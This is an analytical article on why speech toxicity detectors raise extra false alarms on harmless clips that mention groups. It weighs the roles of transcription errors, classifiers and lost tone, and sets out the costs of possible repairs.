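Bell and colleagues write in their introduction that the bias "is not the result of transcription error, but of the classifier itself". When they discuss the corrected transcripts, they make the weaker claim that transcription errors *alone* do not account for the bias.

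The results support the weaker statement well for ETOX and MuTox-ASR. If transcription errors caused the whole gap, correcting them would close it, either by lowering the FPR on clips with a group mention or by raising the FPR on the other clips. The FPR on clips with a group mention did not fall much. The FPR on the other clips would rise enough to close the gap only if the transcription errors had been preventing many false alarms there, and it is hard to see why they would.

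To make the stronger statement about how much transcription contributes, we would need the FPR on clips without a group mention, before and after correction, which Bell and colleagues don't report. The missing figures matter because F1 improved while the FPR on group mentions stayed nearly the same. Better transcripts must therefore have helped the classifiers catch more toxic clips, avoid false alarms on clips without a group mention, or both.

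The published figures are consistent with either possibility, but the two affect the gap differently. Suppose that a classifier catches 175 of 350 toxic clips and raises 200 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.48. If correction helps it catch 15 more toxic clips, F1 rises to 0.51 and the gap doesn't change. If correction instead removes 45 false alarms, F1 also rises to 0.51. If all 45 are among 900 benign clips without a group mention, the FPR for those clips falls by 5 points and the gap widens by 5 points. The transcription part would then be −5 points, meaning that transcription errors had made the system look fairer than it was.

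The more likely explanation is that more toxic clips were caught, at least for a word list, since a list can only flag an insult that appears in the transcript. An and colleagues' finding that Whisper often misses hateful words supports this. But a developer deciding what to buy should not have to guess which explanation is right.

The lack of significance tests also makes it hard to know how precise the result is. Calling the work exploratory is a reasonable defense for a new dataset, but it doesn't fit well with a firm recommendation about where to spend money. Suppose that 700 of the benign clips mention a group and that correction removes 10 flags and adds 10. The 95% interval for the change in FPR would then be about ±1.3 percentage points. That would rule out a large effect on group mentions as a whole, but if the FPR gap were only 3 points, 1.3 points would be nearly half of it. For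 a single term such as "Muslim", with perhaps a few dozen benign clips, the interval would be far wider.

Any errors the annotators overlooked would also make the measured effect of correction too small. The experiment makes it unlikely that transcription errors cause a large share of the false alarms for ETOX and MuTox-ASR, but it doesn't rule out a small share.

### A classifier with no gap to explain

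The conclusion that the classifier causes the excess false alarms holds for two of the three classifiers, but not for Detoxify. Detoxify's FPR was lower on clips that mention a group than on other clips, so its gap was negative and there was no excess to attribute to either the transcriber or the classifier.

This is odd, because Detoxify was trained on the same kinds of comments that led other classifiers to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. One likely reason is that its developers tried to prevent this bias. According to a copy of the software's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Hate speech detection*, they replaced the multilingual model in October 2021 with one also trained to minimize bias. Bell and colleagues probably used this version, since their study is from 2024. If so, Detoxify's result is encouraging evidence that such training also works on speech transcripts.

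But there are less flattering explanations. The builders of MuTox had used Detoxify's own scores to pick clips, which may have kept many of its false alarms out of the test. The thresholds, which Bell and colleagues set to match ETOX's precision, may also have contributed. If *t* is the share of clips that are toxic and *p* is the precision, then

FPR = recall × *t* / (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

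With *t* and *p* fixed, the FPR is proportional to recall. If 18% of clips are toxic and half of all flagged clips are toxic, a classifier that catches 60% of the toxic clips has an FPR of 13%, and one that catches 20% has an FPR of 4%. So when two classifiers have the same precision, the one with fewer false alarms also misses more abuse. Precision was matched on validation clips and didn't match exactly on the test clips, but Detoxify's low FPR probably reflects, at least in part, a threshold at which it flags few clips. With so few flags, any gap would be small, and one might appear at a lower threshold.

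A low rate over all group mentions can also hide a high rate for a few words, since "she" and "guy" count as mentions too. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested a range of hate speech detectors, including two other versions of Detoxify, on written text produced by language models. All but one had trouble with the samples about gay people because they flagged so many harmless ones. Perspective, the Jigsaw scorer, correctly flagged 87 of these samples as hateful and wrongly flagged another 508. One harmless sample that was flagged praises gay people as awesome. No transcriber was involved, and the sentence contains no insult or threat that could explain the flag.

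### Blaming the group word

Harmless clips that mention a group may differ from those that don't in more than the group word, as in the audits of text services. So even when the transcripts are perfect, that word may not be what makes a classifier flag them.

ETOX is the clearest case because a word list can't learn that people often attack Muslims, so its higher FPR on group mentions must come from the words on the list. The list may include some group terms, like the older lists that counted "gay" and "queer" as bad language, or clips that mention people may contain more of the other listed words. For example, Bell and colleagues print the clip "I'm gonna have sex with this guy", which the annotators judged not toxic and marked as a gender mention because of "guy". If ETOX flagged this clip, "sex" would be a far more plausible reason than "guy", but the false alarm would still raise the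 FPR on group mentions.

Research on written text suggests that such differences can be large. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined language models that classify hate speech. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this apparent bias came from reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark included only for certain groups. They accounted for 8 of the 13 false alarms on statements about Black people. The other five would be about 4% of the same statements, close to the figure for other groups. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group mentioned, the differences in false alarms shrank toward zero.

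The result for GLM is hard to reconcile with Perspective's 508 false alarms unless newer language models, unlike older classifiers, have largely stopped flagging sentences because they mention a group. This may well be the case. If so, the cause of the false alarms that come from the classifier depends on the kind of classifier, and a developer should read the flagged sentences before concluding that the group words triggered them.

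In MuTox, reclaimed slurs probably explain little, since most of them are in the ambiguous clips, not the benign ones. Bell and colleagues examined the ambiguous clips separately. ETOX and MuTox-ASR flagged many of them, and did so more often when a clip mentioned a group. But there are only 48 ambiguous clips, split between those that mention a group and those that don't, so a few flags could account for the difference.

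This does not support the transcription explanation, because a correct transcript of "I'm gonna have sex with this guy" also contains "sex". But it does change the remedy, because adding harmless sentences about men to the training data would not help a filter that flags mentions of sex.

### Newer systems and other languages

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of Bell and colleagues' comparison, whether with newer transcribers, with language models as classifiers, or in languages other than English and Spanish.

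In An and colleagues' results, the labels "gold" and "ASR" refer to the text used to train the classifier. Both versions read Whisper's transcripts in the test. On the human recordings, the "gold" pipeline reached an accuracy of 77.0% and the "ASR" pipeline reached 74.7%. Training on error-filled text therefore didn't help, but the comparison doesn't show what correct transcripts would have changed in the test. They also give no separate FPR for harmless sentences that mention groups.

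*Beyond Content* (2026) introduces the newest large dataset, with more than 30,000 audio clips in which annotators marked whether the toxicity lies in the words or in the delivery, such as an aggressive tone. These labels should help researchers study abuse that no transcript can capture, but finding the source of false alarms requires corrected transcripts and labels for group mentions.

Bell and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to languages in which ASR is poorer. When transcripts contain more errors, correcting them can change more flags, so better transcription might be the more productive repair. DeToxy provides a little evidence on this point. Its ASR systems got between 27% and 43% of words wrong, which is as bad as ASR in many neglected languages, yet human transcripts made only a small difference to the trigger scores. All of that speech was in English, however, and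 a system that transcribes English phone calls badly may not fail in the same places as one trained on very little Telugu. The Telugu system might miss the names of local groups entirely, and better transcripts would then expose the classifier's bias instead of reducing the false alarms.

For English and Spanish, much of the missing information would be easy to obtain. Bell and colleagues have released their annotations for all 1,954 clips. If the release includes the corrected transcripts, anybody could run a current classifier on both the corrected and uncorrected versions and report the difference in FPR between clips with and without a group mention, which the original study left out. Testing a current transcriber as well would only require running it once on the audio.

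## What a correct transcript leaves out

Corrected transcripts contain the right words, but toxicity can also depend on how somebody says them. Suppose the host of a street party calls out "Oh, lovely, the Muslims are here" as some neighbors arrive. The remark is a welcome if the host says it warmly but an insult if he says it with a sneer. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a text classifier with a fixed threshold has to flag both remarks or neither.

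A welcome and a hostile remark can have the same transcript and differ only in tone. If a text classifier flags both, the flag on the welcome is a false alarm that correcting the transcript can't remove. The comparison of automatic and corrected transcripts counts this false alarm in the classifier part of the FPR gap, although even an unbiased text classifier could not tell the two remarks apart. Lost tone is therefore a third source of false alarms, and it widens the gap if it causes more of them in clips that mention a group than in other clips.

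In the MuTox guidelines, Costa-jussà and colleagues asked annotators whether the toxicity came from particular words or from the effect on the listener, such as a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat like "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". Even with the audio, annotators could not tell whether the speaker was joking in one clip that Bell and colleagues annotated, which contains the words "We are gonna have a talk, you and me. You fuckers".

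A developer can estimate how much of the classifier part comes from lost sound by asking people who have not heard the clips to judge the corrected transcripts of the false alarms. In the earlier worked example, the classifier flagged 42 of 300 benign clips with a group mention (14%) and 35 of 700 without one (5%), even on corrected transcripts. If readers also judged 9 of the 42 and 7 of the 35 toxic, that would be 3% of the first set of clips and 1% of the second, so lost sound would account for about 2 of the 9 points in the classifier part. The estimate is rough because readers can be biased against group mentions too.

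### One classifier for audio and text

Bell and colleagues looked for the effect of sound more directly by comparing two versions of the MuTox classifier. One, also called MuTox, receives the audio, and the other, MuTox-ASR, receives only Whisper's transcript.

Both versions rely on SONAR, a system that turns a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (*SONAR*, 2023) first trained a text encoder covering 200 languages, largely by translation, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors in any language. They then trained speech encoders to imitate it by minimizing the squared distance between the speech encoder's vector for each recording and the text encoder's vector for its transcript.

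SONAR places speech and text in the same space, so one small classifier can handle both. Costa-jussà and colleagues put three simple layers, with about 600,000 parameters in all, on top of SONAR and trained them on labeled speech and written comments. MuTox scores the vector of the audio, while MuTox-ASR scores the vector of the transcript. Costa-jussà and colleagues describe MuTox as working without text, but Bell and colleagues write that it also takes the transcript.

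Comparing the two versions may not show what sound contributes, even though they use the same classifier and differ only in its input. A speech encoder that met its training target perfectly would give each recording the same vector as its correct transcript, so MuTox too would give the warm and the sneering "Oh, lovely, the Muslims are here" the same score. In practice the two versions' scores differ, with a correlation of 0.79, but the difference may not come from tone.

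### False alarms with and without audio

Bell and colleagues found that MuTox-ASR's FPR rises when a clip mentions a group and that MuTox's falls. The results for particular groups are more mixed:

| Benign clips that mention | MuTox-ASR (transcript) | MuTox (audio) |
|---|---|---|
| Any group | Higher FPR | Lower FPR |
| Women | Higher | Lower |
| Black people | Higher | Higher, but by less |
| White people | Higher still | Higher still, but by less |
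| Muslims | Higher | 0% |

Each entry is relative to the same version's false positive rate on clips that mention no group. Bell and colleagues conclude that access to speech reduces bias against group mentions. They suggest that a model trained on speech but then given none leans too heavily on group words as a sign of toxicity. They also warn that audio does not remove all of the bias, as the results for Black and White people show.

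In the same experiment, MuTox had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers. A detector that flags very little will have few false alarms of any kind, so we need to know how much of MuTox's advantage comes from flagging so little.

### Fewer flags of every kind

Bell and colleagues matched the precision of all the classifiers to ETOX's, so MuTox's FPR, like Detoxify's, is proportional to its recall.

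Costa-jussà and colleagues had earlier measured the recall of both versions at ETOX's precision. Their English development set had 1,945 clips, 325 of them toxic, and the precision was 0.39. MuTox caught 18% of the toxic clips and MuTox-ASR caught 58%. Multiplying recall by the ratio of toxic to benign clips and by the ratio of wrong to right flags gives the FPR:

with audio: 0.18 × (325 / 1,620) × (0.61 / 0.39) ≈ 5.6%

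with the transcript: 0.58 × (325 / 1,620) × (0.61 / 0.39) ≈ 18%

MuTox flagged about 59 toxic clips and 92 benign ones, while MuTox-ASR flagged about 189 toxic and 295 benign. About 61% of each system's flags were wrong, so MuTox had about a third as many false alarms because it raised about a third as many flags.

The pattern is the same in Spanish and on the larger test sets:

| Clips | Recall with audio | Recall with transcript | Implied FPR with audio | Implied FPR with transcript |
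|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, development | 0.18 | 0.58 | 5.6% | 18% |
| English, test | 0.23 | 0.67 | 6.9% | 20% |
| Spanish, development | 0.19 | 0.73 | 7.1% | 27% |
| Spanish, test | 0.32 | 0.74 | 11% | 26% |

Bell and colleagues annotated none of these clips; theirs come from a smaller portion of the MuTox dataset. On their clips, MuTox's precision was markedly higher than MuTox-ASR's, although the thresholds were supposed to make the two equal. If MuTox's precision in English was 0.5 instead of 0.39, for example, its FPR would be 3.6% at the same recall. So MuTox may have done somewhat better than the calculation suggests, but most of the difference from 18% would still come from flagging fewer clips.

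An operator could also get fewer false alarms from MuTox-ASR by raising its threshold. On the English development clips, the transcript version was better than MuTox at ranking toxic clips above benign ones, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.61. At the same false positive rate, it would probably catch more abuse than MuTox.

Fewer flags can also explain two of the group results. The rises in FPR for mentions of Black and White people should shrink when all rates shrink. If MuTox-ASR's FPR went from 18% to 24% when a clip mentioned Black people, cutting both rates to a third would shrink the rise from 6 points to 2. And if 20 benign clips mention Muslims, a detector with an FPR of 5.6% has a 32% chance of flagging none of them, even if mentioning Muslims doesn't lower its FPR.

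### Why the gap changed direction

Lowering all rates by the same proportion can't turn a rise into a fall, so the opposite changes on group mentions need another explanation. MuTox was also the only classifier whose precision and recall both increased when a clip mentioned a group. It caught a larger share of the toxic clips and flagged a smaller share of the benign ones, as we would expect if the audio helped it tell attacks on groups from harmless mentions. This is the study's best evidence that audio helps.

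Chance could also explain a lower FPR on group mentions. If MuTox's FPR were 5% on 700 benign clips that mention a group and 6.5% on 900 that don't, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±2.3 points, assuming the clips are independent. The true FPR could therefore easily be higher on group mentions. Because MuTox's rates are low, its results also depend on few flags.

Raising the threshold could also reverse the gap, even with the same classifier and input, because it changes which clips are flagged. For example, words like "Muslim" might give many harmless sentences a middling score, while a few sentences with no group mention score very high for swearing. A low threshold might then flag 22% of benign clips with a mention and 16% of the others. A high threshold might flag only clips with swearing, at rates of 5% and 6%.

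An easy way to check this would be to raise MuTox-ASR's threshold until it flags as few benign clips as MuTox, then compare the two gaps. The BPSN AUC of Borkan and colleagues, which compares benign clips that mention a group with toxic clips that don't, wouldn't require choosing a threshold.

Even if the reversal is real, tone may not be the cause, because SONAR preserves so little of it. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict three properties of a recording from a model's representation of it: the speaker's gender, whether the intonation was that of a question or a statement, and whether the emotion was anger, happiness, surprise or none. Probes trained on SONAR's vectors did at best barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Probes trained on the internal representations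 of Whisper and of language models that take audio predicted all three accurately. Züfle and colleagues think SONAR's training probably erases such differences because it pulls together sentences with the same meaning.

SONAR's developers at Meta say much the same. *Seamless* (2023) explains that the SONAR space was tuned only to represent meaning, and it describes an extended version with a second encoder for tone and rhythm. The latest version, *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), still trains its speech encoder to reproduce the vectors of correct transcripts.

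Some information about tone may survive in the speech vector even if a probe fails to detect it, and that may be enough to change some scores. But other differences between speech and transcript inputs could matter more. The MuTox classifier was trained partly on 21,924 written comments from Wikipedia, the kind of text in which Dixon and colleagues had found a skew against words like "gay". If the classifier learned that skew from text vectors, it might apply it most strongly to transcripts. A speech vector that only roughly matches the transcript's could then trigger the classifier less often, whatever the speaker's tone.

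Better word recognition is a less likely explanation for MuTox's performance. If MuTox did well because it avoids Whisper's mistakes, correcting the transcripts should have helped MuTox-ASR similarly, but it hardly changed MuTox-ASR's FPR on group mentions.

A developer could isolate the effect of tone by having a speech synthesizer read the corrected transcripts in a neutral voice and running MuTox on those readings. If MuTox flags fewer harmless group mentions in the original recordings than in the neutral readings, the sound of the original voices probably helped it avoid false alarms. If the rates are the same, the difference between MuTox and MuTox-ASR must come from how their encoders represent the words.

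### Clips that listeners could not judge

Bell and colleagues emphasize the 48 ambiguous samples, noting in the abstract that audio is particularly helpful for such samples. MuTox flagged none of them, while MuTox-ASR flagged many.

Detoxify, which works only from the transcript, also flagged none of the 48 clips, so audio is not necessary for this result. A score of zero would also not be very surprising for a detector that flags as little as MuTox does. If MuTox flagged 5.6% of these clips on average, it would flag none of the 48 about 6% of the time. At an average of 3%, it would flag none almost a quarter of the time.

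A flag on one of these clips also can't be assumed to be a false positive, because nobody judged the clips benign. If the man who said "You fuckers" was threatening someone, a flag on that clip would be correct, and MuTox missed a threat. A flag rate of zero is equally consistent with a detector that recognizes jokes and one that overlooks threats.

The annotators had also listened to the audio. If three people who heard the speaker's voice couldn't decide whether a clip was toxic, MuTox probably couldn't have correctly classified it as harmless based on the voice.

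### Later tests of what sound adds

Three later benchmarks compare detectors with and without information about sound. They measure how well the detectors find toxic speech in general, but do not report false alarms on harmless speech that mentions a group.

*ToxicTone*, the Mandarin dataset, labels whether the toxicity of a clip comes from specific words or from an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone. The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on different descriptions of each clip. They used SONAR vectors of the audio or the transcript, features from a model that recognizes emotion in speech, and features from XLS-R, a general speech model that preserves more of the sound. They report precision and recall, from which we can estimate the FPR on the test set's 3,535 benign clips:

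| Input to the classifier | Recall | Precision | Approximate FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR, audio | 50% | 58% | 17% |
| SONAR, transcript | 59% | 56% | 22% |
| SONAR, transcript, plus emotion | 70% | 56% | 26% |
| XLS-R alone | 63% | 59% | 20% |
| SONAR, audio, plus emotion and XLS-R | 61% | 63% | 17% |
| SONAR, transcript, plus emotion and XLS-R | 63% | 65% | 16% |

In the first two rows, as in MuTox, audio raised fewer false alarms but also caught less abuse. Adding emotion alone to the transcript increased both false alarms and the amount of abuse caught. All three inputs with XLS-R caught more abuse than the SONAR transcript alone and raised fewer false alarms, so sound does seem to contain useful information, provided the detector uses features that preserve it.

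The gain from using tone may be smaller on ordinary speech. To build the dataset, the researchers ran a text classifier on about 770,000 transcripts and kept the 52,000 clips that scored above 0.75. A text classifier had therefore already misjudged the words of almost every harmless clip in the dataset, and tone can help most on such clips.

*Beyond Content* presents ToxiAlert-Bench, a dataset of 32,561 clips, 6,728 of which are toxic only through their delivery. Its detector, ToxiAlert, identified the type of toxicity in 92% of the sarcastic clips among these, and in 98% of both the frightening and the sexual ones. General audio models did much worse. GPT-4o Audio got an F1 score of 0.3 out of 100 at detecting whether delivery was a source of toxicity, compared with 83 for ToxiAlert.

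These figures probably overstate how well the detector works. The researchers made 12,816 of the clips by having GPT-4o write harmless sentences and a speech synthesizer perform them in the voices of suitable characters. If most of the clips with toxic delivery are synthetic and most of the safe ones are real recordings, a detector could score well just by recognizing synthetic speech.

The researchers also tested a version of ToxiAlert on DeToxy-B, the English dataset from Ghosh and colleagues, and there it raised many false alarms. It caught 81% of the toxic clips, and its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − FPR, was 72.3%. This implies an FPR of

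1 − (2 × 0.723 − 0.809) ≈ 36%

The same calculation gives GPT-4o Audio an FPR of 10% and a recall of 49%. A detector built to pick up tone can flag more than a third of harmless speech, at least when the recordings differ from its training data.

*AHELM* (2025) tested 14 language models that take audio, along with three pipelines that transcribe the audio and pass the text to GPT-4o. In one test, the systems judged whether clips from MuTox were toxic. In English, the two full-size versions of GPT-4o Audio answered correctly for 69% and 70% of clips, compared with 64% for each pipeline. In Spanish, both models scored 69%, and the pipelines scored between 68% and 69%. Sound may have helped a little in English, but the audio models differ from the text model in more than their input. All nine Gemini models did worse than the pipelines in Spanish, and only two matched the pipelines in English.

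These accuracies are low for a dataset in which most clips are harmless. If the English sample had the same share of toxic clips as MuTox's test set, about 17%, a system that never flagged anything would be right 83% of the time. The better GPT-4o Audio version was wrong on 30% of the clips. Even if it missed every toxic clip, its other errors, 13% of all clips, would be false alarms, so its FPR would be at least 16%. For the pipelines, the minimum would be 23%. The tests were run in the first half of 2025, and current models may do much better.

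*AHELM* tests for bias related to the speaker's voice. A man or a woman says a sentence such as "I need to backspace that error", and the model has to say whether the speaker is more likely to be a programmer or a typist. The correct answer is "unclear". The pipelines, which have no access to the voice, gave that answer 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio and less than half the time for most of the Gemini models. Access to audio can therefore lead a system to stereotype speakers, whether or not it helps with group mentions.

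*When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) tested seven audio-language models on recordings paired with written descriptions that contradicted the audio. The models mostly followed the text, and one model's accuracy on questions about the audio fell from 87.8% to 1.7%. A moderation model that receives both the audio and a faulty transcript might also rely on the transcript.

In other cases, combining the transcript with the audio produces errors that neither input causes alone. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) studied sarcasm detection and found that adding a transcript to the audio created new false positives in 1% to 12% of samples. The models classified the literal words as sincere and treated a lively tone as contradicting them. In one case, a model's explanation cited a "high-pitched, drawn-out tone." The same error could lead a model to classify an enthusiastic "Oh, lovely, the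 Muslims are here" as mockery.

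## Deciding which part of the pipeline to fix

Bell and colleagues advise developers to improve classifiers, not transcription, to reduce bias against group mentions, because correcting the transcripts barely changed the FPR on clips that mention a group. They did not test an improved classifier, so their advice assumes that developers can repair the classifier at a reasonable cost and without making it miss more abuse. Even if the classifier causes all of a 9-point gap, the gap may be hard to remove. Measuring how much of the gap comes from transcription and how much from the classifier shows a developer where to look for a repair, but each repair still needs a before-and-after test on clips not used to build it.

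### From test results to decisions

The developer should decide in advance how large a part of the gap must be to matter. Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points. These invented results, with 95% intervals in brackets, would then call for different actions:

| Classifier part | Transcription part | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (5 to 11) | 0 (−2 to 2) | Repair the classifier |
| 0 (−2 to 2) | 7 (4 to 10) | Find the harmful transcription errors and repair those |
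| 6 (4 to 8) | 5 (3 to 7) | Compare repairs of both parts by cost, then test them together |
| 11 (8 to 14) | −5 (−7 to −3) | Repair the classifier before improving the transcriber |
| 5 (−2 to 12) | 2 (−4 to 8) | Collect more benign clips with group mentions |

Even when the classifier causes a large part of the false alarms, the developer should read the flagged sentences before retraining it. The cause may be a word like "sex" that happens to occur near group terms, or a tone of voice that the transcript doesn't record. Adding more harmless sentences about Muslims to the training data would not fix either problem.

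The negative transcription part deserves particular attention because the gap can widen without anyone planning it, even if the classifier stays the same. In that row, the gap is 6 points and transcription errors are hiding another 5, so the gap could rise towards 11 points if the supplier releases a better transcriber.

When the intervals are too wide to tell which part is at fault, the operator can still reduce the harm by sending flagged clips to a human reviewer instead of deleting them. This helps whether the errors come from the transcriber or the classifier, and the operator can easily reverse the change later.

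### What a budget buys

Suppose a voice chat service has an FPR of 15% on benign clips with a group mention and 6% on the others. The comparison attributes 8 points of the gap to the classifier and 1 to transcription. The service has $50,000 to spend and tries out four repairs on a test set that also contains 400 toxic clips:

| Repair | Cost | FPR with / without a mention | Gap | Toxic clips missed | Points removed per $10,000 |
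|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15% / 6% | 9 | 160 | |
| Raise the threshold | $2,000 | 9% / 4% | 5 | 220 | 20 |
| Cut out non-speech before transcribing | $5,000 | 14% / 5% | 9 | 160 | 0 |
| Retrain the classifier | $40,000 | 10% / 6% | 4 | 170 | 1.25 |
| Replace the transcriber | $50,000 | 13.5% / 5% | 8.5 | 140 | 0.1 |

Raising the threshold reduces the gap at little cost, but it also lets 60 more toxic clips through. For a fairer comparison, we can adjust the threshold after each repair until the system again misses 160 toxic clips. This adjustment undoes the raised threshold, so that repair no longer reduces the gap. If the retrained classifier has a gap of 4.2 points after the adjustment, retraining removes 1.2 points per $10,000. The new transcriber caught more abuse, so the service can raise its threshold. If that brings the gap down to 7.8 points, the new transcriber removes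 0.24 points per $10,000, and retraining is still five times as cost-effective.

Adjusting the threshold is right for comparing repairs, although it would distort the earlier comparison of automatic and corrected transcripts.

Removing non-speech doesn't narrow the gap, but it may be the best value in the table. If the service handles a million benign clips a month and 5% of them mention a group, lowering both FPRs by one point prevents 10,000 false alarms a month. Retraining the classifier prevents 2,500, all among the 50,000 clips that mention a group. Removing non-speech is therefore the better first step for an operator who wants fewer false alarms overall, while retraining is better for one who wants the filter to treat talk about Muslims like other talk. Both fit within the budget here, at a combined cost of $45,000, but the service should test them together because their effects may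 not add up.

### Retraining the classifier

The best-documented repair, used by Dixon and colleagues, is to add harmless training examples that contain the affected words. The developer lists the words that appear in false alarms, collects harmless sentences containing them and retrains the classifier. The developer can also estimate how many examples are needed. By the earlier arithmetic, about 640 comments in Dixon and colleagues' training data contained "gay", and about 370 of these were toxic. Lowering the toxic share to the overall 9.6% would take roughly 3,200 more harmless comments with the word. For a speech filter, transcripts of people talking would be a better source than encyclopedia articles, which are very unlike conversation.

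Adding training examples reduced the differences in false positive rate between terms by 29% in Dixon and colleagues' test. The DeToxy experiment also suggests that new training data can help. Neither result is enough to predict how many points a particular speech filter will gain.

Another approach is to train on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group named. The developer takes "My neighbour is a Muslim", makes a copy with "Christian", gives both the same label and adds a penalty for any difference between their scores *s*:

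loss = classification error + λ |*s*(original) − *s*(copy)|

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty targets the group word directly, but equal scores can still be high. If the classifier gives both sentences 0.8, the penalty is zero and both are still false alarms. The training set should therefore also include pairs like "My Muslim neighbour is here" and "My neighbour is here". Somebody also has to check the pairs, because a stereotype about one group often makes no sense, or is not an insult, when applied to another. The gain may be modest, since Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer found in their audit that swapping groups usually changed scores by fairly small amounts.

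A developer who can't collect more examples can give the existing ones different weights. Surana sorted the comments in Civil Comments by the group mentioned and by toxicity, then gave the rarer combinations more weight. For example, a harmless comment about gay people would count for more during training than a harmless comment about the weather.

The repair improved the ranking of harmless comments for all eight groups tested. BPSN AUC, which compares harmless comments about a group with toxic comments that mention no group, rose from 0.80 to 0.92 for gay and lesbian people and from 0.82 to 0.91 for Muslims. But BNSP AUC, the probability that a toxic comment about the group outscores a harmless comment that mentions no group, fell from 0.95 to 0.85 for women and from 0.95 to 0.83 for Christians. The classifier mostly gave lower scores to both harmless and toxic comments about a group, without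 getting better at telling them apart. With an unchanged threshold, it would probably miss more abuse aimed at the groups the repair was meant to help.

Reweighting also made some of the remaining mistakes more extreme. The original classifier scored none of the harmless comments about gay and lesbian people above 0.99, but the reweighted one scored 4.3% of them that high. That is only about four comments, but similar rates appeared for other groups. A service that automatically deletes comments scoring above 0.99 and sends the rest to a person would have deleted these harmless comments without review, which is the most harmful kind of false alarm.

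Setting a separate threshold for each group takes less work than retraining, but it did not work well for Surana. The thresholds came from validation data, and on the test data the difference in error rate between comments about Muslims and comments not about any group grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can also abstain when it is unsure and leave the decision to a person. In Surana's test, withholding the least confident 20% of decisions reduced the original classifier's error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 1.26%. The excess error on comments about Muslims fell from 9.3 points to 0.8, but on comments about white people it fell only from 19.9 to 13.5, because the classifier was confident about many of its mistakes there. These figures combine false alarms with missed toxicity.

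Abstention may not combine well with other repairs. Surana also tried Group DRO, a training method that keeps increasing the weight of whichever group the model currently handles worst. It improved BPSN AUC for every group, but the model's confidence no longer indicated which decisions were right. Withholding the least confident decisions raised the error rate on the rest.

A service with a million clips a month would also have to send 200,000 of them to human reviewers. Reviewing only the uncertain clips that the classifier has flagged would take far less work, but it can't recover any abuse that the classifier missed.

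### When the speaker repeats somebody else's abuse

Some false alarms come from speech that repeats abuse to reject it, such as "He said Muslims are animals, and that's disgusting". Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, as in a quotation. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models make this distinction when detecting hate speech. The test used replies that human experts had written to hateful statements, many of which repeat the offending phrase.

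GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies. The researchers then added instructions that defined the distinction between using and mentioning hateful language and said that a mention does not make a text hateful. They also gave it worked examples in which it had to decide between use and mention before judging the text. Together, these changes lowered the false positive rate to 1.6%. The examples alone reduced it to 5.0%, and the added instructions alone reduced it to 5.4%.

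The share of hateful statements that GPT-4 caught also fell, from 80.0% to 77.6%. For every 1,000 replies and 1,000 hateful statements, the change prevents about 73 false alarms and lets through 24 more hateful statements. If an operator considers both errors equally bad, the change is worthwhile unless hateful statements outnumber such replies by more than three to one.

"Mention" has two meanings here. "My neighbour is a Muslim" contains a group mention because it names a group, but in the philosophers' sense the speaker *uses* the word "Muslim" rather than mentioning it. Teaching a model this use-mention distinction helps with quoted abuse but would probably do little for plain statements about who somebody is. It could still narrow the FPR gap, since quoted abuse often names a group. GPT-4's original false alarms were very uneven across groups, affecting 12% of replies to hate against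 Jewish people and about 1% of replies to hate against women.

The method needs words like "He said", which transcription errors and short clips can remove. Giving the classifier the preceding few sentences is easy and would help with clips cut too short.

### Moderators that read a written policy

If the classifier is a language model, an operator can change its policy in an afternoon instead of retraining it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky they had labeled by hand. Compared with a list of category definitions, detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

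On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which 27 broke the rules, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were right. This implies about 15 false alarms among the 973 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 1.5%. Bluesky's own moderation system had no false alarms on these posts but caught only 12% of the violations. Gemini performed better overall, but an operator who replaced Bluesky's system with it would see more false alarms. The results don't show how many of those would fall on posts that mention a group.

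In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) looked at groups directly. They gave a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a short official policy and had it classify 480 labeled social media posts. A stronger model analyzed the errors and wrote additional rules, placing exceptions before violations. The small model then classified the posts again and output the rule behind each decision. This let the researchers count how many errors each rule had corrected or caused, and revise or delete the bad rules.

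On new posts from the same collection, HateXplain, the model labeled 56 of 137 non-hateful posts about groups (41%) as hate speech when given only the official policy. With ten added rules it mislabeled 23 (17%), and its F1 for hate speech rose from 72% to 77%. This large drop is not quite a drop in toxicity false alarms, because the "non-hateful" posts included offensive ones. In the training data, the rules that corrected such mistakes moved posts from "hate speech" to "offensive", never to "normal", so a filter that blocks both categories would still have flagged them. With two other models, the added rules cut the share of truly normal posts about groups flagged in either category by 10 to 15 points, which is still substantial.

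The same method produced more false alarms on another collection, Social Bias Frames. The model's main fault there was missing implied insults, and half of the ten new rules described further violations. Accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the model labeled 5 of 27 non-hateful posts about groups as hate speech, up from 2. That increase could be due to chance, but the method's settings allowed this rate to rise by up to 10 percentage points without penalty. An operator who cares about false alarms should set that allowance to zero.

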